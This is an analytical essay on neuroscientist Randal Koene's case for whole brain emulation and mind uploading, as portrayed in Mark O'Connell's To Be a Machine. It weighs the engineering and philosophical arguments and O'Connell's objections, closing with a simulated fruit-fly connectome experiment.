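# Randal Koene in Mark O'Connell's To Be a Machine

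## The book, Randal Koene and whole brain emulation

*To Be a Machine* is a non-fiction book by the Irish writer Mark O'Connell about transhumanism, the movement that holds that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Its subtitle is *Adventures Among Cyborgs, Utopians, Hackers, and the Futurists Solving the Modest Problem of Death*. Doubleday published it in the United States on 28 February 2017, according to NetGalley's listing, and Granta published it in London the same year. According to Penguin Random House's author page for O'Connell, the book won the 2018 Wellcome Book Prize, a British award for writing about health and medicine, and the 2019 Rooney Prize for Irish Literature. On 25 March 2017, the Guardian published a related essay by O'Connell, "Your animal life is over. Machine life has begun."

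*To Be a Machine* defines transhumanism as "a liberation movement advocating nothing less than a total emancipation from biology itself", a definition quoted in Publishers Weekly's review. O'Connell explores the movement by visiting a facility in Arizona that preserves the bodies and severed heads of people who hope for revival, a Pentagon robotics contest, and a company near Pittsburgh whose members implant electronics under their own skin. In San Francisco he meets Randal Koene, a Dutch neuroscientist who wants to make human minds run on something other than a brain.

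### O'Connell and his method

O'Connell came to the subject from literature. McFarlane's *Book Review* (2017), written for a BMJ blog, describes the book as O'Connell's first for a general readership, after a PhD and an academic study of the novelist John Banville. He was also a book critic for Slate. In an interview with The Millions, *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he said that he had no background in science and that this tormented him for a while. He could sense that a claim was mad but lacked the training to refute the argument for it. Eventually he decided that a literary sensibility might be what the topic needed, though he admitted that this sounded slightly self-serving.

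O'Connell told Penguin Random House that he began as a sceptic but didn't want merely to have his scepticism confirmed. He put it more strongly to The Millions: "I wanted to be won over." He wasn't, mainly because of what he came to think about bodies. In *Lives of the Immortalists* (The New Atlantis, 2018), Olga Rachello quotes him saying that he is not a transhumanist but has "a basic sympathy with its premise", namely that human existence as we find it is a suboptimal system.

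O'Connell meets his subjects in person. The review *To Be a Machine* on Aiden O'Reilly's website remarks that the book never mentions an exchange of emails, and that O'Connell always asks about his subjects' childhoods and the moment of their conversion. A reviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books found that each chapter moves from an anecdote to a profile, then to a parallel between the transhumanist's thinking and O'Connell's own. Some parallels are small, as when he accidentally books an extra night at a hotel and, Literary Hub recounts, wonders whether a technological upgrade to his memory might be useful. Others are weightier, such as the birth of his son and a hospital biopsy that frightened him.

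O'Connell's method works well for showing why a person might want to leave the body behind and what that person is like in everyday life. It is a poor way to find out whether the engineering could work, and O'Reilly's website is probably right that O'Connell isn't trying to assess the rigour of the science. For that, readers have to go to Koene's own account of his work and to the technical literature on brain emulation.

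### Randal Koene

Koene was born in the Netherlands in 1971, the son of a particle physicist and an artist. According to a 2012 profile in the East Bay Express, the family moved to Long Island, where they lived on the grounds of Brookhaven National Laboratory, and then to Winnipeg. He became interested in uploading in his early teens through Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars*, in which a city's central computer stores its residents between lives.

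Koene's autobiographical page *hello, world!* presents his education as a search for the right tools. He studied physics in Amsterdam, then took a master's degree in electrical engineering at Delft University of Technology, where he worked on artificial intelligence and information theory. In 1994, while at Delft, he found an online discussion group about mind uploading, run by Joe Strout, an American. His doctorate, at McGill University in Montreal, was in computational neuroscience, the field that models nervous systems mathematically. He studied how the brain acquires memories and moves them into long-term storage.

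O'Connell reports that Koene was cautious at McGill about revealing why he was studying the brain, because he feared people would think him a fantasist. Strout's recollection in *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*, a 2014 Popular Science profile, supports this. He said that older neuroscientists would discuss whole brain emulation over a beer but not in public, because it was too fringe for anyone seeking grants.

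Accounts differ on who named the field. Carboncopies, the organisation Koene later co-founded, says he proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. According to Popular Science, Strout's discussion group settled on it together, and Koene's own page credits "our small group of early pioneers". His part in the field's founding document is clearer. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on what emulating a brain would take. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that came out of the workshop, lists Koene among the participants it thanks. He contributed to the discussion but did not co-write the roadmap.

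After McGill, Koene modelled memory circuits at Boston University and, with the VU University in Amsterdam, developed software that simulates how neurons grow their branches. In 2008 he went to Spain to direct a neuroengineering department at the research organisation Tecnalia. According to Koene's page, that job turned out as it did because of the financial crisis; he told Popular Science that his employers didn't want to take risks and didn't care much about emulation. In 2010 he moved to California to join Halcyon Molecular, a DNA-sequencing company whose leaders promised him time for his own project. After it closed in 2012, he worked with the Russian internet entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov, and later with the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson on plans for Kernel, a brain-interface company that launched in 2016.

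### Carboncopies

Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in May 2010. Its stated aim was to support work towards substrate-independent minds, Koene's term for minds that could run on more than one kind of physical material, or substrate, such as neural tissue or silicon. The East Bay Express noted that Gildert was no longer involved by 2012.

In the years before the book, Carboncopies was much closer to a network with a plan than to a laboratory, though Publishers Weekly lists "whole-brain emulation labs" among the places O'Connell takes his readers. An early Carboncopies page describes it as a "science-curation effort" that connects relevant work across many disciplines, and around 2013 its list of activities consisted of conference proceedings, workshops, a coffee-table book and updates to the roadmap. Researchers elsewhere ran the experiments, usually for other reasons,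 such as understanding disease.

Popular Science reported that Koene kept a chart of overlapping circles divided according to the roadmap's objectives. Researchers whose work happened to be useful were in the outer circle, and those who shared his goal were in a smaller inner one. The magazine's reporter went with him to see a chip designer who was negotiating to take over a factory in France. Koene suggested that the factory might also make a neural interface that a Berkeley group was designing. "This is what I do," he said afterwards. Several of the scientists whose work he relied on were wary of the association. Jose Carmena, one of the Berkeley researchers, said that the two camps shared intermediate goals, like recording from as many neurons as possible, but not the final one.

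Carboncopies has since begun its own research, all of it on computers or on paper, and none of its listed projects involves slicing or imaging a brain. The Internal Revenue Service recognised it as a non-profit foundation in 2017. Carboncopies describes the Brain Emulation Challenge as its main project. The team generates virtual brain tissue whose workings it knows completely, gives competitors the kind of data a scan would yield, and scores how well they reconstruct the circuit. Nobody can score reconstructions of real tissue this way, because nobody knows its workings completely. The foundation also maintains simulation software, an ethics framework and an update of the Oxford roadmap.

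### How whole brain emulation would work

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to build a computer model that behaves as that brain does. The hoped-for result is mind uploading, in which a person's mind continues on a machine.

The word "emulation" carries a technical meaning here. A simulation only has to match a system's outward results, while an emulation has to reproduce the internal causes that lead to them. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Take a system with a state x that changes under a rule f in response to inputs I, and that produces outputs O through a second rule g:

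x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains can't strictly meet this standard, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically and two near-identical copies would drift apart. The paper therefore suggests a softer test, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already in the brain.

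*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

**Scanning.** The roadmap assumes that technicians would chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice, most likely with an electron microscope. The scan has to cover the whole brain and be fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across or less. Workshop participants thought that this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The scan also has to capture whatever determines how each connection behaves, but electron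 microscopy shows shape well and reveals little about which receptors, ion channels and signalling chemicals are present. Partly for this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues would first record the activity of the living brain. The recordings add to the wiring diagram of which neurons connect by helping to establish how strongly and how fast they respond, and researchers can check the finished model against them.

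To turn the scan into a model, software has to align the slices, correct distortions, fill in lost data and trace each neuron from one image to the next. It must then find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate the parameters that govern each one's behaviour. The result is a database of parts and a set of equations for how they affect one another. In principle, building the model doesn't require knowing why a given brain region is organised as it is.

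The main open question is how much detail the equations need. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants settled on levels 4 to 6, which run from networks of spiking neurons, through the electrical properties of cell membranes, to concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of a cell. Two participants suspected that protein-level detail might be necessary at first. These guesses all depend on scale separation, the assumption that at some level, what happens below can be summarised without changing what happens above. Computers have this property, which is why one machine can emulate another without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too.

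To run the model, a computer has to hold the state of every part, update it fast enough and pass signals between processors without long delays. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, so the model's connections must also change, or it could not learn. Raw speed is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 0.1 petaflops, or a hundred trillion operations a second, which a single advanced graphics chip can manage. The simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds.

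Sensory deprivation impairs human thinking within days, so a human emulation would need something to sense and act on, either through a simulated body in a virtual environment or through a robot connected to the model. The body simulation has to turn motor signals into movement, send sensations back, and supply at least some of the hormones and nutrients that affect the brain. Some learned control of movement resides in the spinal cord. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulated brain attached to a generic spinal cord might adapt, but could spend months of subjective time essentially paralysed. Scanning the person's own cord would add little work, since it has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

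Progress on these steps is very uneven across species, as the position that Zanichelli and colleagues describe for 2025 makes clear:

| Animal | Recording activity | Mapping the wiring | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (302 neurons) | About half of all neurons at once | About ten complete maps | Simulated worms with bodies reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete, proofread maps of adult brains | Whole-brain models predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
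| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Mostly single circuits |
| Mouse | About a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Proof-of-concept cortical circuits |
| Human | Tiny regions, in clinical settings | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons fully proofread | Human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as feasibility tests |

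Even the worm models fall short of Koene's goal, which is to copy one individual. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements, starting with a list of parts and a complete scan. Higher levels include a model that shows generic brain activity and then one that keeps most of the memories and skills of the original brain. Above that they place an emulation with conscious experience, and one that counts as a continuation of the original person. They leave these last two unexamined because of the conceptual difficulties. Zanichelli and colleagues also set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality, both of which mind uploading in Koene's sense requires.

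## Koene's argument for uploading minds

Koene thinks that a good enough emulation would have consciousness and personality, and that people ought to build one. These two claims need separate arguments, because somebody could accept that uploading is possible without seeing any reason to want it.

### The case as O'Connell reports it

O'Connell heard the argument from Koene in person. According to the review *To Be a Machine* on Aiden O'Reilly's website, he writes that he thought "obsessively" about whole brain emulation for weeks and months after leaving San Francisco. The reviewer calls their conversations a high point of the book and describes Koene as working out how to extract the process of mind from the flesh of the brain.

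Koene's later remarks suggest that the caution O'Connell describes at McGill came from worry about his reputation rather than doubts about the idea. In 2012 he told the East Bay Express that one of his biggest accomplishments was getting prominent scientists to take whole brain emulation seriously in public. He remained careful about his associations, telling Popular Science that transhumanists "lack rigor". He also dislikes the phrase "mind uploading" because it makes people picture a self moving onto a disk. How We Get To Next's *Would You Like to Be Uploaded to a Computer When You Die?* (about late 2016) describes him wincing at it.

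### Why Koene thinks uploading is possible

Koene sets out the argument more fully in his own articles and interviews. It has three steps:

1. The mind, conscious awareness included, is what the machinery of the brain does.
2. That activity is information processing, which scientists could in principle describe mathematically.
3. Another device that carried out the same processing would produce the same mind.

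Koene summarized this argument in a few sentences for Gizmodo's *Will We Ever Be Able to Upload a Mind*, a 2018 round-up of expert opinion. He wrote that most scientists' "default hypothesis" is that mind and awareness emerge from the operations of the brain's biological machinery. He added, "That hypothesis has withstood every test so far."

Koene is probably right about what most scientists believe. In the introduction to Blackford and Broderick's *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), Damien Broderick quotes the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel describing the mind as a set of operations that the brain carries out. Koene's remark about tests is harder to assess, because he doesn't list any. He offered Luke Muehlhauser one piece of evidence in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). After some kinds of brain damage, patients can retrain a healthy part of the brain to take over the lost function.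 That suggests a mental function isn't always tied to one piece of tissue, though Koene admits that this doesn't hold for every function. But nobody has built a whole human emulation and checked it for experience, so the hypothesis has passed tests only as a claim about biological brains.

Koene's idea that people are information goes back to his teenage reading of Clarke. "We're all information," he told the East Bay Express. He told Vice that he thinks of people as processes interacting with information, and that memory, in the engineer's sense, is any previous action that affects a future one. Memory in this sense includes whatever makes a concert pianist play in a certain way, as well as the ability to recall a grandmother's face, and so it covers most of what we would call personality.

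To capture this processing, Koene relies on system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from the signals that enter and leave it. An engineer can draw a box around a piece of brain, decide which signals matter, and look for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. With a computer chip, the engineer would track whether voltages are above or below a threshold and ignore the heat. Koene accepts that no copy can be infinitely precise, but a digital recording of music is also imprecise and still captures what listeners care about. He told Muehlhauser that the brain does a lot to make itself predictable, such as using bursts of spikes and redundant groups of neurons so that its regions can communicate reliably. If a brain region can ignore the fine noise in its neighbour's signals, an emulation presumably can too.

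This is the strongest part of his case, though the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis disputes it in the same Gizmodo article. Nicolelis accepts that the mind depends on information in brain tissue but thinks digital methods can't extract it.

Koene's favourite evidence comes from Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California. Berger's team worked on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that turns short-term memories into long-term ones. In an experiment published in 2011, the researchers chemically cut the link between two of its subregions in rats and implanted a chip that reproduced the usual pattern of signals between them. The rats could remember which lever earned a reward when the chip was on, but lost the ability to store long-term memories when it was off. Koene told Popular Science that this shows, in principle, that one can analyse an unknown circuit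 and build something to replace it, and that the entire brain is just many circuits. He argues in Gizmodo that replacing them all would in essence be whole brain emulation.

The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The East Bay Express points out that the chip had to learn from working tissue, so it couldn't have replaced a part that was already damaged. Koene himself told the paper that the chip wasn't storing meaningful memories. The rest of each rat's brain was still alive, so the result can't show whether a brain made entirely of chips would experience anything.

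Koene's step from working circuits to a conscious mind depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything that does the same thing has the same state. He told Vice that an experience is a mechanism, a kind of processing inside the brain, and that he is "convinced" a copy of all that processing would include self-awareness and the person's sense of humour. He doesn't think engineers have to explain consciousness first, and compares them to a bricklayer who couldn't design a bridge but could copy one brick by brick.

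A conscious copy might still be somebody else, and Koene's view on this question has changed. Carboncopies' summary of a December 2011 interview, *SIM video podcast interview with Dr. Randal A. Koene*, describes him as long undecided, but recently inclined to think that the details of the procedure might matter. He took a firmer position in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), written with the computer scientist Keith Wiley. Koene and Wiley argue that replacing a brain bit by bit is no better at preserving the person than scanning the brain, destroying it and running the copy.

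### Why Koene thinks people should do it

Koene's earliest reason for wanting to upload minds came from his boyhood interest in exploration and creative work. He told Vice that running out of time was the most frustrating thing. An upload could take on art or science projects that take longer than a normal lifetime. It could also go where bodies can't, and he wondered in Popular Science what it would be like to travel really close to the sun.

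He also wants minds to run faster than the brain allows. He told How We Get To Next that a neuron can fire at most 100 to 1,000 times a second, far slower than a transistor can switch, and that anyone who keeps part of a biological brain has to slow down to match it. In Gizmodo he calls this the "human thriving" argument. People could choose to take part in things that only machines can now register, such as events lasting a few microseconds.

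Koene is more guarded about death. He values back-ups and, according to a sceptical New Atlantis writer's notes on one of his talks, proposed moving what is "most precious to us" to different environments. He told How We Get To Next that he would very much like to be uploaded and, being in his forties, had to get on with it, but shortly afterwards he said "this isn't about me". He also thinks uploading could solve a problem that longer lives will create. According to the 2011 summary, he considers it urgent to find ways for long-lived people to combine wisdom with fresh ideas.

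The main reason Koene gave Vice for uploading minds is adaptability. In Gizmodo, he argues that people who can't modify their minds are stuck in an evolutionary niche, and that niches tend to disappear. AI might soon leave human thought with only a minor role. He calls this the "survival argument".

The reasons so far make uploading desirable, but Koene gives the premise that makes it seem necessary in the abstract of *Embracing competitive developments* (2011), a paper on competition and natural selection. He argues, roughly, that selection operates at every scale and that the patterns that compete successfully shape what the universe contains. In his account, evolution produced human thought because it helped genes survive in Earth's biosphere. But people live their lives in their minds, so they have more interest in the survival of their patterns of thought than in that of their DNA. He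 concludes that "we need to escape" a balance that evolution struck for the benefit of genes.

The value premise in Koene's argument is his claim about what people have an interest in. It means that the pattern of a mind deserves to survive more than anything else, whatever body carries it. For someone who accepts this, staying biological means slowly losing what matters most. Someone who values bodily life for its own sake can agree with Koene about evolution and still have no reason to upload.

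The premise also doesn't specify whose pattern has to survive, and Koene's reasons imply different answers. A person who wants a back-up or hopes to pursue long projects needs an accurate copy of themselves. The survival argument concerns the species, which might adapt just as well through new minds that people can modify but that aren't copies of anyone.

Koene prefers emulation out of caution. The 2011 abstract includes a warning that a mind able to rewrite what it finds rewarding might lose any fixed purpose and become nihilistic, passive or even self-destructive, so most changes to human intelligence could endanger survival. He calls emulation the most conservative of six known routes to substrate-independent minds, because it copies what already works. Researchers would then have access to every operation of the mind and could make small, tentative changes.

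Koene gets close to calling uploading an imperative in these statements, but never does. His strongest phrase, "something very important that we all need to work on", comes from How We Get To Next. He is milder in his Gizmodo answer, saying that adapting "may well be" a requirement for survival. According to the 2011 summary, he was more worried about time. He feared that economic disruption could make the work impossible, and argued that doing nothing isn't inherently safe, since somebody will develop these technologies anyway.

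### Other portraits of Koene

O'Connell and the East Bay Express reporter both look for the origins of Koene's idea in his childhood. O'Connell weighs his doubts by relating the idea to his own life, while the reporter takes hers to three Berkeley academics, including the philosopher John Searle, who calls the whole enterprise "bullshit". She also asks about funding, which Koene estimated at perhaps $1 million a year for mind-uploading research. He was seeking more for "cyborcells", tiny wireless probes that would record brain activity and draw their power from infrared light. His start-up for this, NeuraLink Co., was a different company from Elon Musk's Neuralink, which came later.

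The East Bay Express profile also covers the breakdown of Koene's marriage, and connects uploading with a wish to undo mistakes and read other people's feelings more accurately. It omits his secrecy at McGill and barely covers evolution, so his motives seem more personal than they do in his own writing. It is also less precise about the science. According to the profile, Koene thinks consciousness will simply appear if the neural connections are mapped correctly, whereas he told Muehlhauser that researchers would probably also need extensive recordings of brain activity.

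Carboncopies presents Koene mainly through projects and publications. Its *Media* page lists O'Connell's Guardian essay first but omits his book and the East Bay Express profile. The blurb for the essay describes scientists and billionaires in California who think the technology is "only a few years away". Koene himself predicted in about late 2016 that emulating an entire human brain would be possible within 75 years.

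The organisation also tends to talk about public benefits. Foresight Institute's *Why? @ Whole Brain Emulation Workshop 2023*, a summary of a talk by Carboncopies' president Anita Fowler, includes medicine, hunger and the climate crisis among the reasons for emulation. It doesn't mention Koene's boyhood frustration at running out of time. Carboncopies has been open about the risks, though. Its summary of the 2011 interview includes Koene's fears that somebody might own or manipulate the information that makes up a person's mind, and that an arms race might develop.

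### Koene's statements since 2023

AI has become more prominent in the discussions Koene takes part in. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) describes a Carboncopies workshop that Koene opened and for which he interviewed three researchers. In May 2023 he spoke at a two-day meeting in Oxfordshire organised by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies. The meeting was held partly to ask whether faster work on emulation could reduce the risk from AI. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years.

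Koene's talk was about engineering. According to the summary in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he wanted researchers to prioritize system identification and reconstruction, not just collect more data. A brain model has a huge number of unknown parameters, with far too many possible combinations to search, and small errors accumulate from one part to the next. He therefore called for ways to measure success, separate data for checking the models, and a gradual approach that begins with computer simulations.

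Much of this repeated what he had told Muehlhauser in 2014, when he complained that the Oxford roadmap concentrated on brain structure and neglected system identification. But in 2014 the first project on his list was a platform for wireless probes that would record from living brains, whereas by 2023 he wanted to start by practising on simulated ones. The Foresight summary doesn't mention consciousness or the reasons for uploading, so it is evidence only of a change in method.

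Two undated sources are consistent with this. According to the description of an interview in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Ethics, Challenges, and Future of Whole Brain Emulation & AGI*, Koene discusses equal access to AI and data ownership, which is close to a worry he had in 2011. The takeaways from a question-and-answer session in Foresight Institute's *Neurotech* describe emulation as a leap comparable to the evolution of brains, but say that predictions of technology bringing either destruction or salvation are often overhyped.

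## O'Connell's objections to uploading and the replies to them

O'Connell raises his objections in the middle of scenes, in his reflections after he got home, and in interviews after the book came out, rather than setting out a formal case against Koene. Some concern whether an emulation could have a mind, and others whether anyone should want to become an emulation.

### The paradox of materialism

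O'Connell sees a "strange paradox" in the idea of uploading. The idea starts from strict materialism, the view that the mind is the product of physical things interacting, and ends up as "a conviction that mind and matter are separate, or separable". Matthew Parkinson-Bennett quotes the passage in *Thinking Machines* (Dublin Review of Books, 2017) and calls this the central contradiction of transhumanist thought. At least one transhumanist, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins of Millsaps College, agrees. The New Atlantis reports his view that hopes of uploading depend on treating the mind as dualists do, as something distinct from the body.

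Functionalism gives Koene a good answer. A chess program needs a computer to run, and everything it does is a physical event in some machine, but it doesn't need any particular machine. Somebody can copy it from a laptop to a phone without anything immaterial passing between them. The phone's circuits go through the same steps. So "separable" can mean that a mind could exist with no matter at all, as a dualist thinks, or only that it could exist in different matter, as a functionalist thinks. O'Connell conflates the two in his sentence, but a materialist can accept the second.

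The charge of inconsistency therefore fails, but it exposes a gap in Koene's case. Digestion is entirely physical, yet a computer can't digest food. Materialism alone doesn't establish whether minds are like chess programs or like digestion, and Koene's "default hypothesis", that the mind emerges from the brain's machinery, is compatible with both. He needs a further reason to think that the right organisation is enough to produce a mind.

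The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014), offers one. Imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on insisting that they are conscious. Chalmers sees three possibilities:

- Consciousness vanishes at a single replacement, in which case one tiny component makes the difference between a full inner life and none.
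- It fades, in which case the person might at some stage see in black and white while sincerely reporting full colour.
- It stays throughout.

He finds the last by far the most plausible, and concludes that systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states.

This is a serious argument, though it assumes, as Chalmers acknowledges, that perfect artificial neurons are possible. Chalmers thinks consciousness involves something over and above the physical facts, so he isn't a materialist, but he still expects a good enough upload to be conscious. Belief in uploading therefore doesn't require the "absolute materialism" O'Connell describes.

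### The brain as a machine

In an interview with Gerry Gaffney, *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk* (2017), O'Connell said that transhumanism can't take root in somebody's psyche "unless you already think of the human being as a machine". In the book, he similarly writes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's vision might appeal to people who already accept "the mechanistic view".

The first step of Koene's argument is that the mind is what the brain's machinery does, and the second is that this activity is information processing. O'Connell seems to object to the second step. He told The Millions that he "instinctively" rejects computational ideas of the mind. He would be denying the first step if "machine" just means a physical system that works by cause and effect.

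O'Connell offers a partial argument for this. He said people tend to model the mind on the most pervasive technology of their day, such as clockwork in the Renaissance and steam engines in the Victorian era. Psychoanalysis was full of steam metaphors. The computer metaphor may well be discarded too, but the failure of earlier metaphors doesn't show what is wrong with this one. Computational models also make predictions that researchers can test. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that experiments confirmed most of what one fly-brain model predicted about feeding and grooming.

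O'Connell doesn't press the point. In the same interview he said the computer metaphor was "as good as any we have", and that being human had "something to do with not being a machine", which he admitted wasn't a great answer. He doesn't accept Koene's second step, but he gives little reason to think it false.

O'Connell is more persuasive about value. He told The Millions that if people measure themselves by how well they compute, they will always lose to machines eventually. In his survival argument, Koene treats a minor role for human thought as a kind of defeat, but someone who doesn't see life as a contest in processing has less reason to be alarmed by that role. Koene could reply that a species dies out when its niche disappears, whether or not it thought it was competing.

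### Loving mammals

The chapter on Koene ends at O'Connell's home. A review of the book on Aiden O'Reilly's website quotes the closing lines, in which O'Connell realises that he never loved his wife and son more than "when I thought of them as mammals", then drags his "animal body" out of bed to join them. Elsewhere in the book, he tries to explain to a group of self-described cyborgs that his love for his son is "a bodily experience", and describes the slender bones of the boy's shoulders and the softness of his neck. He told The Millions that existing as disembodied data seemed "a fate literally worse than death".

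These passages combine a claim about what a mind is with a claim about what is worth wanting. The first is that this kind of love happens in a body, so a mind without one couldn't have it. Koene can accept nearly all of that. The feel of a child's shoulders reaches a father's brain as signals from his skin, and the simulated body in the Oxford roadmap was meant to supply such signals. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes later work in neuroscience that places models of neural circuits in simulated bodies, and the bodies in simulated surroundings, because each affects the others. O'Connell has given a good reason to simulate more of the person, but he hasn't ruled out uploading, because he doesn't try to show that a simulated body couldn't support this kind of love.

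O'Connell's claim about what is worth wanting is harder to answer, and Koene may not need to answer it. If O'Connell would rather have a short life as an animal among animals than a long one as software, he isn't making a mistake. He values particular living bodies, other people's as much as his own, rather than a pattern of thought or a set of genes.

But O'Connell's preference gives nobody else a reason to refuse, and he doesn't treat it as final. When asked whether he wanted to be even a little bit machine, he said he might change his mind. His 73-year-old father had told him that the transhumanists might be onto something.

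### Old religion in new terms

O'Connell writes that he could hear "the murmur of ancient ideas" beneath the talk of future technology, among them reincarnation and the transmigration of souls. His favourite comparison is with the Gnostics, religious sects of the ancient world. He told Gaffney that the Gnostics believed a lower, evil god had made human bodies, and that people had to escape the flesh and become pure spirit.

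Scholars of religion have extended the comparison by looking at how transhumanists treat information. The Gnostics believed that the real person was a divine spark trapped in matter. On this account, believers in uploading similarly see the real person as a pattern of information, which technology will release from the husk of the body. They say they reject the supernatural, but their digital realm serves many of the same purposes.

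Some of what Koene says fits the comparison with Gnosticism well, especially his remark that "we're all information", but the rest fits badly. The Gnostics wanted to leave matter behind, whereas Koene wants minds to have more kinds of matter to choose from. An emulation would still need processors and a power supply for as long as it ran.

Even if the hope of uploading exactly resembled a religious one, that wouldn't show that uploading is impossible. Alchemists dreamed of turning other metals into gold, and physicists can now do it, though only in tiny amounts and at great expense. According to O'Connell, transhumanists reply in a similar way, admitting the overlap with religion but saying that technology can deliver what religion has always promised.

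An idea's ancestry can still be a reason for caution. For thousands of years people have hoped to outlive their bodies, so the confidence of those who now expect to do so is weak evidence that they will. That should make readers warier of Koene's timetable, a human emulation within 75 years, than of his argument that one is possible in principle.

### A brain that keeps changing

O'Connell's most scientific objection is that experience makes brains "constantly reorganise themselves, both physically and functionally". Parkinson-Bennett extends this objection by asking whether a mind extracted today would differ from one extracted next year, after its owner had learned Mandarin. He suspects that believers in uploading imagine the same mind loading every morning, as Microsoft Word does.

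It would, but so would the person. An upload made today would be a copy of today's person, and could then learn Mandarin itself, provided that its connections were able to change. The difficulty lies in making them change correctly. Suppose we divide the state of a brain into its fast electrical activity, a, and its slowly changing structure, w, with I for the inputs:

a(t+1) = f(I, a(t), w(t)), w(t+1) = h(a(t), w(t))

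The second equation describes learning. A scan of a dead brain could at best give w at a single moment. It can't directly show h, the rule by which experience alters the structure, and an emulation with the wrong rule might begin as a good likeness and gradually become a different person. Researchers would have to work out h from recordings and experiments on living brains.

Researchers have little data on plasticity so far. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by plasticity, from fixed connections to connections that grow and disappear. They report that no substantial plasticity data exist for larval zebrafish, and that the worm models cover only seconds of activity. Researchers also cannot rely on a standard map of a species, because even in worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between animals.

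O'Connell's objection counts heavily against any forecast that a detailed scan will soon be enough for emulation. It doesn't show that emulation is impossible, since a computer might still be able to simulate a process that changes according to rules.

### Would the copy be you?

According to Mockingbird's *The New Gnosticism of the Transhumanists* (2017), O'Connell kept wondering, while drinking beer with Koene, what exactly Koene envisioned when he thought about an uploaded self. Functionalism doesn't settle whether that self would be the same person as the original. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would share his organisation and conscious states, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

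He gives one argument that uploading doesn't preserve the person and one that it does. Suppose that technicians upload Dave without harming him. The man, BioDave, still seems to be Dave, and the upload, DigiDave, seems to be a copy. But then it's hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Now suppose that they replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. No single month's work seems enough to end his life, so the fully artificial Dave at the end should still be Dave. If he can survive the replacement over years, it's hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, or all at once.

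Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is confident only that gradual replacement is safer, which Koene and Wiley deny. The destructive scan in the Oxford roadmap is the kind that worries Chalmers. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent leaned towards saying that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31 per cent leaned towards saying that the person would die.

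### Emulation research since the book

Most of the evidence on how much researchers can learn from a brain's wiring diagram appeared after O'Connell wrote. Zanichelli and colleagues describe great progress from a low base. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that storing the images of a human brain would take 2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes. Working out how a circuit behaves from its structure alone remains an unsolved problem.

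In October 2026 Minnick and colleagues tested that last problem directly. They turned a map of one female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons with 35.7 million synapses. Every neuron followed the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing at a threshold. The team kept the settings of the earlier fly-brain model and did not train the network. They then connected it to a simulated body, so that smells and looming objects activated the sensory neurons and the motor neurons moved the legs.

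Twenty simulated flies, each with different starting conditions, walked through nine arenas that held 32 sources of odour behind walls.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Wiring as mapped | 95% |
| Same number of connections per neuron, partners shuffled | 18% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | About 7% |
| Recorded leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The simulated fly's behaviour evidently depends a great deal on the pattern of wiring, which supports Koene. The last row supports O'Connell, because the same leg commands were almost useless once the network was cut off from its surroundings. The experiment also bears on O'Connell's point about changing brains. When the researchers added a rule by which dopamine weakened certain synapses, the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached.

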